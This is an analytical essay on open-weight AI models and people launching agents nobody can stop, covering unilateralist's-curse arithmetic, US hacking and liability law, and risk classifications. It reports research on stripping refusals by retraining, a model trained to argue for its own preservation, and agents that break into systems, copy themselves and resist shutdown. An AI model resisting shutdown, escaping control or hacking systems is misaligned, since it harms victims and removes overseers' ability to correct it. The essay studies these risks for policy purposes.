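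When Z.ai announced the more capable GLM-5.3 in August, it held back the weights for two weeks of safety work and gave selected security partners early access. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged it would have no control over how people changed or used the model once the weights were released.

### How long safeguards last

Developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests after it has learned most of what it knows. Anyone with the weights can continue the training with different examples, and the refusals fade while most of the abilities remain. Filters that check a model's inputs and outputs are even easier to avoid, because they are separate programs that the user can choose not to run.

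In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested whether open-weight models still refuse harmful requests after tampering. They tried nine ways of tampering with each of 21 models, including five that other researchers had hardened. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, because a model that agrees to everything but no longer works well is of little use. A grader rated the answers to harmful requests from 0 (a refusal or a useless answer) to 1 (full and convincing help). For every model, at least one attack pushed the score above 0.74. Most of these models were small, with up to 8 billion parameters. But Casper and colleagues think that enough further training can undo the safeguards of any model, and they report that people have already altered thousands of open-weight models to remove their safeguards.

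Developers can do better by keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models on text from which they had removed material related to biological weapons. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on that material, whereas earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred. However, O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run more. The models could also still use the removed information when somebody supplied it, and an agent with a web browser may be able to find it on its own.

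Filtering training data seems to work for keeping knowledge out of a model, but not for instilling propensities such as refusing harmful requests. This makes it less useful for preventing deliberate launches, because a launcher mainly needs to change what the model is willing to do. It is also doubtful that filtering would work for hacking knowledge, since attackers and defenders need to know many of the same things.

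Accepting shutdown is also a propensity. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes a model trained to treat its continued operation as worth preserving. When it later played a university help-desk assistant during an account migration, it argued clearly for its own preservation but didn't refuse to cooperate or deceive anyone. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) found that even ordinary-looking training data can make small open models more likely to resist shutdown, although the effects were often modest and didn't always recur in repeated training runs.

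Resistance to shutdown matters most once the agent can act on it, for instance by copying itself to another machine first.

### The unilateralist's curse

Z.ai could publish GLM-5.2 without anyone else's agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict access to their best hacking models, but this couldn't keep a similar model from the public once another company had one and chose to release it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses situations like this. When many well-meaning people can each take an action alone, the one who most overestimates its value tends to go ahead, so harmful actions are taken too often. In the paper's clearest historical example, many people could have brought rabbits into Australia and hadn't, but in 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin released a dozen or two because he thought they could do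 little harm.

In their model, each person estimates the value of an act to everyone, and each estimate is the true value plus a random error. People act if their own estimate is above zero. If the act is really harmful and each person has a probability p of wrongly thinking it good, then for N people:

chance that at least one acts = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, so the harm is as large as a typical error. A person acts only if their error is greater than +1, which has a probability of 0.16. With five people, the chance that all of them hold back is 0.84^5, or 0.42, so the chance that somebody acts is 0.58. With twenty people, it is 0.97. Nobody in the model is selfish or biased, and the average of the twenty estimates would probably be close to the truth, but the most optimistic person can act alone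 regardless of the average.

The same formula gives the chance that somebody acts when the act is worse or more people can do it:

| People able to act | True value −1 | True value −2 | True value −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 0.97 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| 100 | over 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 | 0.74 |

An act can therefore be so bad that only one person in 740 would misjudge it and still be likely to happen if a thousand people can do it.

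Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. People can share what they know before anyone acts, although this is difficult if they can't identify one another or if the information itself is dangerous. They can also vote. If five people with the errors above follow the majority, the chance of a harmful act falls from 58% to about 3%, because at least three of them would have to be wrong. Or they can defer to a law, an institution or an arbitrary member of the group, such as the tallest, while still disagreeing in private. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until a conference the following February produced guidelines.

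People can also correct for the curse without communicating. Each can reason that their own decision matters only if everybody else has decided against acting, which suggests that they themselves have missed something. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* uses this to argue that the curse affects only people who naively trust their own judgement. But if everyone stayed passive for this reason, their passivity would no longer be evidence of anything. The solution is for each person who favours the act to go ahead only some of the time. With 15 people who are each right 75% of the time, and for whom a harmful act is as bad as a missed good one, the right rate is about 15%. The chance of a harmful act then falls from 99% to about 43%, whereas a majority vote would reduce it to about 2%. Few people would work all this out before releasing something.

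### What the model leaves out

The arithmetic assumes that people's errors are independent, which is doubtful for AI developers who read the same papers and attend the same conferences. If twenty developers all made the same error, the chance of a harmful act would be 16%, the same as for one developer, instead of 97%. Real groups are somewhere in between. But shared errors also weaken the remedies, because a group whose members all make the same mistake will vote for the harmful act.

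One person can also block a good act. If the act's true value is +1 and each of five people can veto it, the same arithmetic gives a 58% chance that at least one wrongly does. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have such vetoes, although they often use them to serve national interests. A rule that every leading developer must approve each new open model would therefore stop harmful releases but also block many good ones. A majority vote rarely leads to either kind of mistake.

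It is also unclear who should vote. In an earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas worry that their advice could help already powerful groups, such as mafia bosses, to coordinate. The leading AI companies would look a lot like a cartel if they voted on whether anyone could publish a free competitor to their products.

The historical record doesn't clearly favor conformity either. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, and most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues admit that following their principle in the past might not have made the world better, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession against them. They reply that people may remember the mavericks who succeeded,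 and that earlier societies may have been too conformist for other reasons. The 2013 version adds that the past successes of science may amount to a single lucky bet, since their outcomes were correlated. These replies are reasonable, but they mean that no one can tell from the curse alone whether there is currently too much unilateral action or too little.

Armstrong (2016) argues in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the curse is most serious where society has no later safeguard to catch mistakes, as with rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and he thought future AI would be all three. By contrast, a chemist who finds a promising drug should usually pass it on despite worries about side effects, because later trials exist to catch them. No later trial could take back a model whose weights have been released, so open weights fit his description of the serious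 cases well.

### Publishing a model

The curse applies quite well to publishing a powerful model, since several companies can each do it alone and their decisions affect everyone. The fit is imperfect because companies want customers as well as the common good, and Sivesind suggests that Chinese companies use permissive licences partly to get around American export controls. A developer can also argue that a rival will soon publish something similar. This is often true, and it reduces the harm any one release does, but every developer can use the same excuse.

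The curse is a problem only if publishing model weights is harmful. If it is beneficial, it's good that any one company can go ahead without the others, and there is a strong case that publication has been beneficial so far. Open weights let outsiders study models that they could never afford to build, and Palisade, the Toronto group and Anthropic all used them to study self-copying. Open weights also spread power more widely. When the US government had Fable 5 switched off, its customers could do nothing, whereas people running GLM-5.2 on their own machines didn't need permission from any company or government.

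Open models also help defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company used GLM-5.2 to investigate because guardrails stopped leading American models from helping. Axios also reports that Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws and argues that an open world needs "an open shield". The Hugging Face case is stronger evidence because the victim of an AI attack got more help from an open model than from closed ones. Companies could fix this by giving trusted defenders less restricted access, though that would probably suit large organisations better than volunteers who maintain free software.

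Defense is also slower than attack in some areas. A published model can help attackers and defenders find a flaw on the same day, but the defenders then have to repair every affected machine. John Gallagher of the security company Viakoo told Sivesind that cheap offensive AI would do the most damage to devices whose owners seldom patch them, such as old security cameras and building controls.

GLM-5.2's release may well have done more good than harm so far, but that is little evidence that releasing the next model will. Publishing weights is also irreversible, whereas a company that keeps them private today can still publish them next year. Casper and colleagues therefore recommend releasing models in stages, so that developers can watch for unexpected uses while they can still change their plans.

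Z.ai did a small version of this with GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restrictions with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic. The two-week delay allowed some of the information-sharing that Bostrom and colleagues recommend, but Z.ai still made the decision alone. It also left very little time to patch vulnerable systems. The Slammer worm infected machines whose owners had had six months to install the patch.

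### Launching an agent

Once a model is public, far more people can decide whether to use it to launch an agent that nobody can stop. Launching such an agent is presumably much worse than publishing a model, so each person is less likely to mistake it for a good idea. That might not be enough to prevent a launch. In the table, the chance that somebody acts is 97% with twenty developers and a true value of −1, and still 74% with a thousand hobbyists and a true value of −3.

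The curse describes reckless launchers fairly well. They may be after fun or money and not the common good, but most would presumably hold back if they saw the danger clearly, so the launch comes from whoever underestimates it most. It also describes a sincere successionist who wants a worthy successor to humanity and releases an AI that isn't one. Out of all the people who hope to find a worthy AI, the one who acts first is likely to be the one who most overrates their candidate. (A successionist who would be content with any successor at all is different, because better information about the AI wouldn't change their mind.)

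Someone who wants to kill as many people as possible may estimate the harm perfectly and launch the agent because of it, so they aren't making this kind of mistake. Discussion won't correct them, they won't respect a vote, and a warning about how dangerous the agent is may encourage them. The risk from malicious launchers depends only on their numbers and their access, as in the earlier multiplication.

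Whether mistaken or malicious launchers matter more depends partly on how obvious the danger is. The earlier illustration assumed that one person in 100 million had murderous intent and would persist. If errors follow a bell curve, honest mistakes are more common than that until the true value falls below about −5.6. Nobody knows whether real errors follow the curve that far out, but the general trend seems right. As it becomes clearer that launching a kind of agent would be a catastrophe, fewer people will do it by mistake, while the number who want the catastrophe stays about the same. Good public evidence about the danger should therefore reduce reckless launches a lot and malicious ones very little.

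### A vulnerable world

Bostrom's "vulnerable world" hypothesis combines the two decisions. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey, but there might be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back. In his main example, anyone can make a nuclear bomb by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. The authorities try to keep the method secret, but someone who opposes the secrecy decides alone to publish it. Extortionists, nihilists and people who only want to "see what would happen" then destroy cities.

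Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that technology will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world changes in at least one of three ways. At present, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing what nearly everyone condemns, the world has no reliable way to solve global problems that need cooperation, and people's motives vary so widely that a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great harm to themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a drop in world output of more than half for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

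An open-weight model would be a black ball if ordinary people could use it to launch agents that caused devastation, and if defenders with similar models couldn't prevent this. GLM-5.2 was not one, since people have had it for months without anything close to devastation. The condition about defenders matters because an AI model that helps an attacker can also help repair the systems under attack, whereas nuclear weapons have no good defence. Bostrom allows that a period of vulnerability can end when protective technology arrives. With published weights, better protection would be almost the only way to end it, because nobody can collect all the copies.

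*Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a sceptical reply to Bostrom, objects that nobody has produced data showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage with guns, germs or computer hacking. It also warns against basing policy on extreme cases. This is a good objection to the claim that the world is already becoming more vulnerable, but it is weaker against the hypothesis itself, because an easy way to make nuclear weapons wouldn't have shown up in any trend before somebody discovered it. Similarly, earlier harmless releases give a company only limited evidence about whether it can safely publish a model that can do something new.

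## Who is responsible in law and in morals

A federal jury convicted Robert Morris under a computer crime law that Congress had amended two years before he released his worm. The law applied to anyone who intentionally got into certain computers without authorisation and, by damaging data or keeping legitimate users out, caused losses of $1,000 or more.

Morris argued on appeal, among other things, that the word "intentionally" in the law applied to causing damage, which he hadn't intended, as well as to gaining access. The word appeared once, before the part about access, and in *United States v. Morris* the Second Circuit held that it applied only to that part. The 1984 version of the law had stated the mental requirement twice, before access and again before damage, but in 1986 Congress kept only the first. Prosecutors therefore had to prove that Morris meant to get into computers without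 permission, but not that he meant to harm them.

Morris also argued that he had only exceeded the access he already had, since he held accounts at several universities and could properly send mail across the network. The court answered that he had used a hole in the mail program to get into other people's machines, not to send mail, and that his worm had guessed passwords for computers where he had no account. It made no difference that the worm did the breaking in, because Morris had designed it to do that.

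The judge sentenced Morris to three years of probation and 400 hours of community service, and fined him $10,050. He didn't go to prison.

### Three grades of damage

Congress has since rewritten this part of the law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The current text, in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 1030*, has three grades of damage:

| Grade | What prosecutors must prove | Usual maximum, first offence |
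|---|---|---|
| Intentional damage | The person knowingly sent a program or command and meant to cause damage | 10 years |
| Reckless damage | The person intentionally got into a computer without authorisation and recklessly damaged it | 5 years |
| Other damage | The person intentionally got in without authorisation and caused damage and loss, even by accident | 1 year |

The maximums of five and ten years apply only if the offence causes one of several listed harms, such as $5,000 of losses, a physical injury, or damage to ten computers within a year. A self-copying agent could quickly reach the ten-computer threshold. The maximum is life imprisonment if someone intentionally damages computers and recklessly causes a death by doing so.

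"Reckless" here refers only to the damage. Under the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *15.28 Reckless Damage to a Protected Computer*, prosecutors must first prove that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. Someone who is reckless about whether their agent will break in falls outside all three grades.

Suppose that three people each start an agent on open weights, and that each agent ends up crashing a hospital's computers.

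One of them ordered it to cause as much damage as possible. This is intentional damage, and it shouldn't matter that the agent picked the hospital, since the launcher sent the command and wanted damage of that kind. The law also punishes attempts, so a failed agent wouldn't be a defence. (The owner of ChaosGPT would have a better one, that the whole thing was a joke.)

Another launcher ordered the agent only to survive. If the instruction was to copy itself onto other people's machines, this is close to Morris's case: the launcher intended the access and was probably reckless about the damage. If the instruction was "stay running", the launcher can say they expected the agent to rent its servers honestly. Prosecutors would then need evidence that the launcher meant it to break in, such as messages to a friend or hacking tools in the harness. Courts sometimes treat people who deliberately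 avoid learning a fact as if they knew it, but that only substitutes for knowledge, and these grades of the offence require intent.

The last person told the agent to fix bugs and stopped checking on it. However careless this was, none of the three grades clearly applies. The Second Circuit quotes a 1986 Senate report explaining that Congress didn't want to punish "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access. The senators wanted to spare people who opened someone else's file by accident, which was sensible when people mostly got into computers by hand.

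The penalties therefore depend much more on what the launcher wanted than on how dangerous the launch was. An agent told to survive might be the hardest of the three to remove, yet its launcher could have a better defence than someone who ordered a brief attack. Starting an agent that nobody can stop is an offence under these provisions only if the agent breaks in or prosecutors can prove an attempt.

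In *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, Yampolskiy (2015) argued that very little could be done about AI made malevolent on purpose until making it was a crime. That is an overstatement for people who order an AI to do harm, because existing law already covers them. It is more accurate for someone who wants an agent to be beyond control and is careful not to say what it should do next.

### The debate after the break-ins of 2026

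No company ordered the break-ins that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed in 2026, so they resemble the unattended agent more than they resemble the other two cases. Legal experts cited in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026), an Associated Press report from September, thought any criminal investigation would face an extremely high burden. One of them, the former Justice Department official Kiran Raj, said that even if an agent acts intentionally, it would be hard to attribute this to the company. The statute requires the same person to have both the intention and the connection to the break-in, but in these cases the closest thing to an intention was in the software.

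Other lawyers disagreed. Michael Zweiback, a former federal prosecutor, told Tucker that the department had statutes it could use against a company that tested agents recklessly. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the privacy lawyer Elimu Kajunju, who thinks only the first company could plausibly say that it didn't know its agents might do this. Leonard Bailey, who used to run a cybercrime unit at the Justice Department, said he wouldn't look to the hacking statute as it stands. Bailey seems to be right about the statute, because the jury instruction on reckless damage requires intent, and knowing that an agent might break in is different from intending it to. But Kajunju's point matters for negligence, including by private individuals, because anyone who leaves a capable agent unsupervised after the summer of 2026 has had plenty of warning.

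Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compared AI models to a tiger when speaking to Tucker. An owner who puts no lock on the cage, Nelson argued, is responsible for what the tiger does, even without intending it, because the owner knew what it could do. Nelson wasn't sure that AI models were quite that dangerous. Someone who deliberately launches an autonomous AI is more like an owner who opens the cage on purpose. Nelson's comparison understates the owner's liability in civil law, since American courts have traditionally made people who keep wild animals pay for the harm the animals do, however securely they were caged. It is a poor guide to the hacking statute, which doesn't punish people for weak security.

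Such a person would be much easier to prosecute than OpenAI. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, told Congress that the bureau should pursue people who create rogue models "for the specific purpose and with the intention to commit a criminal act". The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that a presidential order in June had already directed the Justice Department to prioritize pursuing people who use AI agents for nefarious purposes. Both policies fit someone who orders harm, but they fit a successionist rather badly because setting an AI free is not in itself a criminal purpose.

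By late September the FBI had announced no investigation into the companies, and the court cases that followed were civil. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that a legal nonprofit, LASST, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on 29 September, arguing that the company "is responsible for the conduct of its agents". According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the suit relies on California's hacking law, which covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a system or *causes* someone else's system to be accessed. That wording suits agents better than the federal statute's does. OpenAI called the suit completely without merit.

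California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He alleges in the complaint that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). He also accuses the company of obstructing the state's investigations. If a court accepts that such attacks are foreseeable, later victims could use the same argument against individuals.

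US Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October. It would amend the federal hacking statute to make the operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable. Developers would be liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions when they knew, or should have known, that their agent could hack.

Accounts differ on when operators would be liable. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley wanted users to be liable for reckless deployment, which would cover the person who left a bug-fixing agent alone if they had ignored a serious risk. 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, describes a narrower rule, under which operators would be liable only if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage. That rule would still cover many people who launch survival agents, but a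 careless owner could say that they never knew.

### Who pays

Civil courts can order a person who launched an AI to compensate victims without proof of a crime. A victim may sue under the federal hacking statute, but only over a violation of it, so the victim would still have to prove intent. The statute also does not allow claims under it for negligent software design. Most victims would therefore do better suing under state law.

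A victim would usually sue for negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. It is hard to imagine a precaution that would make it reasonable to start a dangerous agent and give up the means of stopping it. In California, at least, a law that took effect in January 2026 bars people who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in their defence that it "autonomously caused the harm". The law applies to an individual who downloads a model just as it does to OpenAI. It removes only that defence, though, and the victim still has to prove their case.

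Negligence works less well when everyone has been careful. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether it is an adequate standard if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk that agents will harm other people. The alternative is strict liability, under which people pay for the harm they cause even if they took every precaution. American courts apply it to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. Roughly, the activity has to be uncommon and carry a serious risk of physical harm even when people do it carefully.

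Launching an uncontrollable agent could meet both conditions for strict liability. Running an ordinary agent probably wouldn't, because millions of people do it. Victims of an uncontrollable agent who had lost only money or data might still struggle to show physical harm. Strict liability would also add little to the case against deliberate launchers, since a court would probably find them at fault anyway. It would mainly affect developers, and Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, urged senators to make them strictly liable.

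Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, made the most developed case for this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He would have the law treat training and deploying advanced AI with unpredictable abilities as abnormally dangerous, and would require insurance. His most original proposal deals with catastrophes that would be too large for any defendant to pay for, or would leave no court to hear the case. Courts would charge developers for those risks in advance by awarding punitive damages when a smaller accident showed that a developer had taken them.

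A simplified version of the sum is:

punitive damages = expected unpayable harm ÷ chance of a smaller accident that reaches court

Suppose that releasing a system carries a one-in-a-million chance of $10 trillion in harm, which the developer could not pay for, and a one-in-a-hundred chance of a minor accident. The expected value of the harm the developer could not pay for is $10 million, so the developer should pay an extra $1 billion for each minor accident. A developer who expected to pay this would have a reason to reduce the larger risk before anything went wrong.

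The proposal would need changes in the law. Courts usually award punitive damages for malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court has said that awards more than about nine times the ordinary damages will rarely be constitutional. If the minor accident did $1 million of damage, Weil's method would produce an award of $1 billion, a thousand times the damage. The method would also be nearly useless against a hobbyist, who could pay neither $1 billion nor $10 trillion.

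Several bills in Congress would make developers easier to sue. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Hawley and Durbin, would classify AI systems as products (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes a House bill that would help third parties sue. For now, there are few precedents for dividing liability between the companies that design AI and the people who deploy it, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026).

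### Frontier AI laws

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, regulates developers who train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state, and the law protects employees who raise safety concerns. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

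SB 53 doesn't apply to someone who downloads a model and tells it to survive, because that person has not trained a frontier model. The European Union's AI Act also puts its main duties for the most powerful models on the companies that provide them, and its rules for people who deploy AI exclude personal, non-professional use. Individuals who launch an autonomous AI are therefore mostly subject to ordinary criminal and civil law.

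SB 53 is more useful against a launcher who works inside an AI company. It requires a large developer's plan to cover catastrophic risks from the developer's own internal use of a model. If an executive decided to "take it off the leash", the company might be breaking its published commitments, and a colleague who reported this would have legal protection.

### The responsibility gap

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines could leave nobody to blame. People normally hold a machine's operator responsible because the operator knows roughly what it will do and can control it. A machine that keeps learning may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted or prevented. Blaming them would then be unfair, and blaming the machine makes little sense. Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such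 machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they cause.

One reply to Matthias is that a launcher who chose to give up control is still responsible for what follows. People blame a drunk driver for a crash, even though the driver couldn't control the car properly at that moment, because the crash resulted from the decision to drink and drive. Matthias's argument is persuasive because people sympathize with operators who would have prevented the harm if they could, but a launcher who destroyed the only password doesn't deserve that sympathy.

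This reply is mostly right, but partly by definition, because "deliberate" already excludes people who didn't understand the danger. Someone who copied a harness from a video without understanding it deserves less blame, though perhaps still some for not finding out.

It remains uncertain how much launchers are answerable for because they chose to give up control. Suppose someone releases an agent to fund itself through donations, and over ten months its copies edit their instruction files until one of them starts blackmailing people. The launcher is to blame for releasing something that could change without supervision. But it seems wrong to blame them for the blackmail as if they had ordered it, because they neither wanted it nor could have predicted it in any detail. The less foreseeable the result, the more the responsibility gap Matthias described returns.

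Luck also complicates responsibility. Two people might launch identical survival agents, one of which stops running within an hour because a credit card fails, while the other spreads and shuts down an ambulance service. Both launchers took the same risk and made equally bad decisions, but most people would blame the second more, and the law would certainly punish that person more. Because the second launcher has victims to compensate, it is easier to defend making that person pay more than to defend thinking the first is a better person.

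### Publishers, believers and the agent itself

A launch usually depends on people who didn't intend it, including those who published the model, wrote the harness and rented out the servers. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) points out that open models make it especially hard to decide which of them should pay. Moral blame doesn't have to be divided among them the way damages do, so a publisher can be seriously at fault without the launcher being any less guilty.

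A publisher's blame seems to depend on how much the release added to what launchers could already do, and on whether the publisher skipped an easy precaution. Auto-GPT's developer attached a warning to continuous mode, which is some evidence of care but also shows that he foresaw the problem and released the setting anyway. Kash Patel told Congress that the government can't punish people who lawfully create something that a criminal then changes and spreads. That is a sensible limit on prison sentences, because without it people might be afraid to publish useful software. But publishers could still owe something to the victims, and could still have a duty to test what their model will do once somebody has removed its safeguards.

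A sincere successionist believes they are doing good. This is mostly irrelevant in law, as was Morris's wish to expose poor security. Whether it excuses them morally depends on what they are wrong about. If they release an AI because they have been tricked into thinking it harmless, they have made a mistake of fact, which may excuse them if they checked carefully. If they know it may kill people and think this acceptable, their sincerity hardly excuses them, just as it hardly excuses Aum's members, who sincerely believed that killing could be a kindness.

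Someone who frees an AI because they think it is suffering has a better case. In 2015, Yampolskiy listed "machine rights fighters" among those who might help an unsafe AI to escape. If the AI were suffering, such people would have a serious moral reason to help it. But they could go to the press or to a court, or ask the company to pause the AI. Releasing it puts billions of people at risk without their consent, and they would have no right to make that decision alone, even if they were correct about the suffering.

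If the agent is only a tool, its choices are just part of how the launcher's plan worked out. If it can understand reasons and act on them, it might share the blame without making the launcher any less guilty, as a hired killer does with the person who hired him. Criminal law has a similar rule for accomplices who can't be guilty themselves, so an adult who gets a small child to steal is treated as the thief. But that rule depends on the adult wanting the theft, so it helps prosecutors when an agent follows orders and does little when the agent does something its launcher didn't expect.

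Suppose a launcher tells an agent to survive without hurting anyone, and it hurts someone anyway. The instruction should count in the launcher's favour, but only a little if they had no good reason to think the agent would follow it. Punishing the agent wouldn't be enough either, because deleting one copy leaves the others running, and nobody knows whether the threat of deletion would deter them as prison deters people.

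### The limits of punishment

Criminal penalties deter people who expect to face them. Someone who wants everyone dead and believes the agent will succeed has no reason to fear a life sentence. They might fear it if they thought the agent would probably fail, which is one advantage of good defences. Penalties also do little to deter a reckless launcher who is sure nothing will go wrong, because they don't expect to do anything that deserves punishment.

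The police also have to find the launcher. The owner of MJ Rathbun came forward voluntarily but anonymously, and nobody has identified the author of Slammer after more than twenty years. A launcher with $20,000 and a 10% chance of being caught can expect to lose at most $2,000 in damages, whether the agent does $10 million or $10 billion of harm. The threat of prison adds to the deterrent, but it also depends on catching them.

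Some proposals therefore put duties on AI providers. CyberScoop describes a bill from Senator Mark Warner that would require providers to link every agent to the identity of its human operator. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports on a House bill to create standards for identifying agents and the people behind them, though these would be voluntary for most organisations. Someone deliberately launching a rogue AI would be unlikely to follow the standards voluntarily, but websites could refuse agents that carried no identification. The AI Kill Switch Act, described in Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), would require leading companies to be able to shut down their models and let the government order a shutdown.

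Suppliers are easier to find than launchers, and they usually have money and expect to survive. They can also act before any harm occurs. But checking every customer's identity would take some privacy from honest users, and criminals could use stolen names. These duties would also work much better for rented models and servers than for open weights on a home machine. In that case, the last supplier able to intervene is the publisher, and only before it releases the weights.

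## Misuse, misalignment or a third category

A court can punish someone for launching an autonomous AI without classifying the risk, but companies and governments have to classify it because they tend to plan for AI risks one category at a time. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* mentions, for instance, that xAI's safety policy divides the major risks into malicious use and loss of control. A deliberate launch could fit either category, so if a company has a separate team for each, each team might leave it to the other.

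### Where existing schemes put it

Yampolskiy's 2015 taxonomy sorts dangerous AIs by how and when they became dangerous. The cause can be people acting on purpose, people making mistakes, the environment (a cosmic ray might flip a bit in memory), or the AI changing itself, and each can happen before or after deployment. A deliberate launch counts as "on purpose" at either stage. A programmer might build a hostile AI, or a hacker might take a system meant to cure cancer and reverse one sign in the formula that scores its results, so that it tries to cause as much cancer as it can.

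Yampolskiy considers AI made hostile on purpose the most dangerous type, because its designer can also include every other kind of flaw. He adds that critics who dismiss AI risk as a side effect of particular designs have no answer to this type. But his "on purpose" category is broad enough to include both military drones that a commander can recall and agents that nobody can recall.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, describe a common division between misuse, in which people use AI "in an unethical manner", and accidents, in which AI systems behave in unintended ways. They add structural risks, which would be much the same even if any one person behaved differently. A deliberate launch looks like misuse, but it can also be a structural risk. If a billion people have access to a dangerous agent and ten of them would launch it, stopping one still leaves nine others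 who would.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, put "the deliberate dissemination of uncontrolled AI agents" under malicious use, next to bioterrorism and propaganda. A separate category, "rogue AIs", covers systems that go wrong on their own, for instance by drifting away from their goals or seeking power. They also write that malicious people could create rogue AIs on purpose, which makes the names confusing. "Malicious" also poorly describes some of the people they have in mind, such as users who grow fond of a chatbot and demand its freedom.

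Bengio and colleagues made nearly the opposite choice in the *International AI Safety Report*. They divide risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and discuss loss of control under malfunctions. That section includes a paragraph on people who direct an AI to undermine human control, although an AI that does this on request hasn't malfunctioned. The schemes differ because Hendrycks and colleagues start from the launcher's motive, while Bengio and colleagues start from the resulting situation.

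Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Shadow Self*, try to end such confusion with formal definitions. They treat an agent as a function *f* that takes a scenario *s*, made up of a context, a request and some tools, and returns an action. Loss of control occurs whenever the action *f(s)* falls outside the set of ethical actions. They then divide it up:

- Misuse: the scenario is malicious, or someone has intentionally compromised the agent.
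- Malfunction: the scenario is benign and nobody has compromised the agent, but it doesn't work reliably.
- Misalignment: the scenario is benign and the agent works reliably, but it still acts unethically.

An agent told to destroy humanity is therefore a case of misuse, whatever other goals it has. This classification is simple, but it uses the phrase "loss of control" very broadly. Chen and colleagues count it as loss of control when a chatbot explains how to make a petrol bomb to a user who wants revenge, even though the user got what they asked for.

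The definitions also give odd results when someone tells an agent only to keep itself running. If the launcher means no harm, the scenario is arguably benign, so any harm the agent does would count as misalignment. If the same launcher had first trained away the model's refusals, the harm would probably count as misuse. The classification doesn't depend on whether anyone can stop the agent.

Classifying these cases is hard partly because people mean different things by loss of control. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reviewed the definitions in the AI literature and found no satisfactory consensus, and definitions from defence, aviation and nuclear power didn't resolve the disagreement.

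### Misuse, because a person meant it

The simplest answer is that a deliberate launch is misuse because somebody chose it. A launcher who can't recall an agent still launched it on purpose, just as an arsonist who can't put out a fire still set it on purpose. Shah and colleagues define misuse as a user intentionally using an AI "to cause harm, against the intent of the developer", and they count modifying or deploying the AI as using it. Someone who retrains an open-weight model and sends it out to kill people clearly fits this definition.

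The definition fits successionists and pranksters less well, because they may not be using the AI *to cause harm*. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's looser wording could include both, since releasing something dangerous without other people's consent is unethical even when the motive is kind.

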